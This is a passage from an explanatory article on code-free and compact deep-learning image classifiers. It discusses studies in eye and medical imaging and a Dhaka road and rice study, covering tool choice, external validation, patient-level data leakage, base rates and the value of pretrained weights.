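The labels already existed and Google supplied the computing, so the experiment tested only whether a lack of skill would stop the two doctors. They overcame it in a short time, at least for a prototype. The experiment doesn't show how they would have managed if they had needed to collect and grade the images themselves.

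Results depend on which tool the doctor picks. Korot, Guan and colleagues (2021) compared six tools on four medical datasets in *Code-free deep learning for multi-modality medical image classification*. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the network's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

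Average scores ranged from 72.0 for Apple's tool to 93.9 for Amazon's, on a scale up to 100. A beginner who chose the weakest tool might wrongly blame the images for the poor results.

Later projects have had mixed results on outside data. The table shows three code-free systems reviewed in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2024).

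| Task | Accuracy on original data | Accuracy on outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy in images from handheld cameras | 97% | 97% |
| Stages of cataract surgery in videos | 96% | 93% |
| A patient's sex from a retinal photograph | 86.5% | 78.6% |

For the surgery videos, precision fell from 81% to 54%, a larger drop than in accuracy. Outside eye medicine, a code-free classifier that judged how deeply stomach tumours had grown reached 89.3% accuracy on an external test, according to *Use of Endoscopic Images in the Prediction of Submucosal Invasion*. That was better than an earlier network built in the usual way.

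The review doesn't establish whether experts would have avoided the drops that the doctors' systems suffered, because Wong and colleagues list no outside results for any of the five expert-built systems in their comparison. The system that predicts a patient's sex did about as well as a well-known one designed by engineers, according to *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. Its makers had unusually easy access to labels, because the UK Biobank health study had already collected eye images from some 85,000 volunteers.

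### Mistakes in testing

People who use code-free tools don't have to design a network, but they still have to design a fair test. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Bachir, Bachir and colleagues, 2026) describes a glaucoma classifier trained on 9,540 public images. Training took less than two hours, and precision and recall were both 92.5%, but the researchers divided the images at random without keeping each patient's pictures together. If photographs of one person appeared in both the training and test sets, the network could have scored well partly by recognising that person's eyes.

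Shenoy, Samra and colleagues (2026), clinicians in Leicester with little coding experience, used three code-free tools to detect swelling of the optic nerve caused by pressure in the skull (*Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema*). They had only 813 images from 289 patients, and they kept each patient entirely in the training set or the test set. The best tool ranked an affected eye above an unaffected one about 90% of the time.

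All three tools started from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, which helps explain why a few hundred images could be enough. The team still needed a hospital's records to find the patients, experts to confirm each diagnosis and three people to grade how severe the swelling was. Neither project tested its classifier on images from another source.

A single summary score can also hide a serious weakness. The classifier in *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* had an average precision of 0.987, where 1 is perfect, but it missed about 23% of the fractures at its normal setting.

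The share of sick patients in the test set also matters. Half of Bachir and colleagues' images showed glaucoma that needed a referral, and the network found 91% of those while wrongly flagging 6% of the others. If it screened 1,000 people, of whom 30 needed a referral, it would find about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 58 of the others. Only about a third of the people it flagged would need a referral, compared with 92.5% in the study. A doctor may understand this problem better than a programmer, but the tool won't correct for it automatically.

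These published projects show that people without coding experience can build a promising classifier, but not how often those who try succeed. Someone who ran out of labelled images, or whose classifier never worked, would be unlikely to write a paper about it.

### A compact network in Dhaka

Small teams with coding skills can also design a modest network and train it from scratch. Suny, Ul Islam and Hossain (2026), at the University of Dhaka, tried this in *Reliable Deep Learning for Small-Scale Classifications*. Their network had only two convolutional layers, followed by three fully connected layers, and they tested it on public image collections from Bangladesh.

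| Task | Categories | Compact network | Best larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-rickshaws | 3 | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Blocked and clear footpaths | 2 | 83.5% | 86.9% |
| Damaged and undamaged roads | 2 | 87.8% | 100% |
| Varieties of rice | 35 | 56.9% | 86.9% |

The road collection had only 450 images, and training the compact network on it took less than seven minutes. The network classified 79 of 90 test images correctly, an accuracy of 87.8%. Since 72% of the images showed damaged roads, a program that always answered "damaged" would have got about 65 right. The larger networks in the road and rice tests started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning them took up to 17 minutes for the roads and 45 minutes for the rice.

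Suny and colleagues conclude that their design matched or even beat much larger networks, but it came last in every comparison in the table. However, it has only about 5 million parameters, a fifth as many as ResNet-50, which could matter on a drone or a dashboard camera. For the footpaths, a loss of 3.4 points may be acceptable in exchange for a smaller network.

For the rice, the loss was 30 points, even though the collection had 400 original images of each variety and the team had added three altered copies of each image. The team could run both kinds of training in under an hour, so computing was not the obstacle. The larger network did far better with the same labelled images, so a shortage of labels held back only the network that started from random weights. Whether to use pretrained weights was the most important decision, and a builder who doesn't know about them could spend months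 collecting more images of rice.
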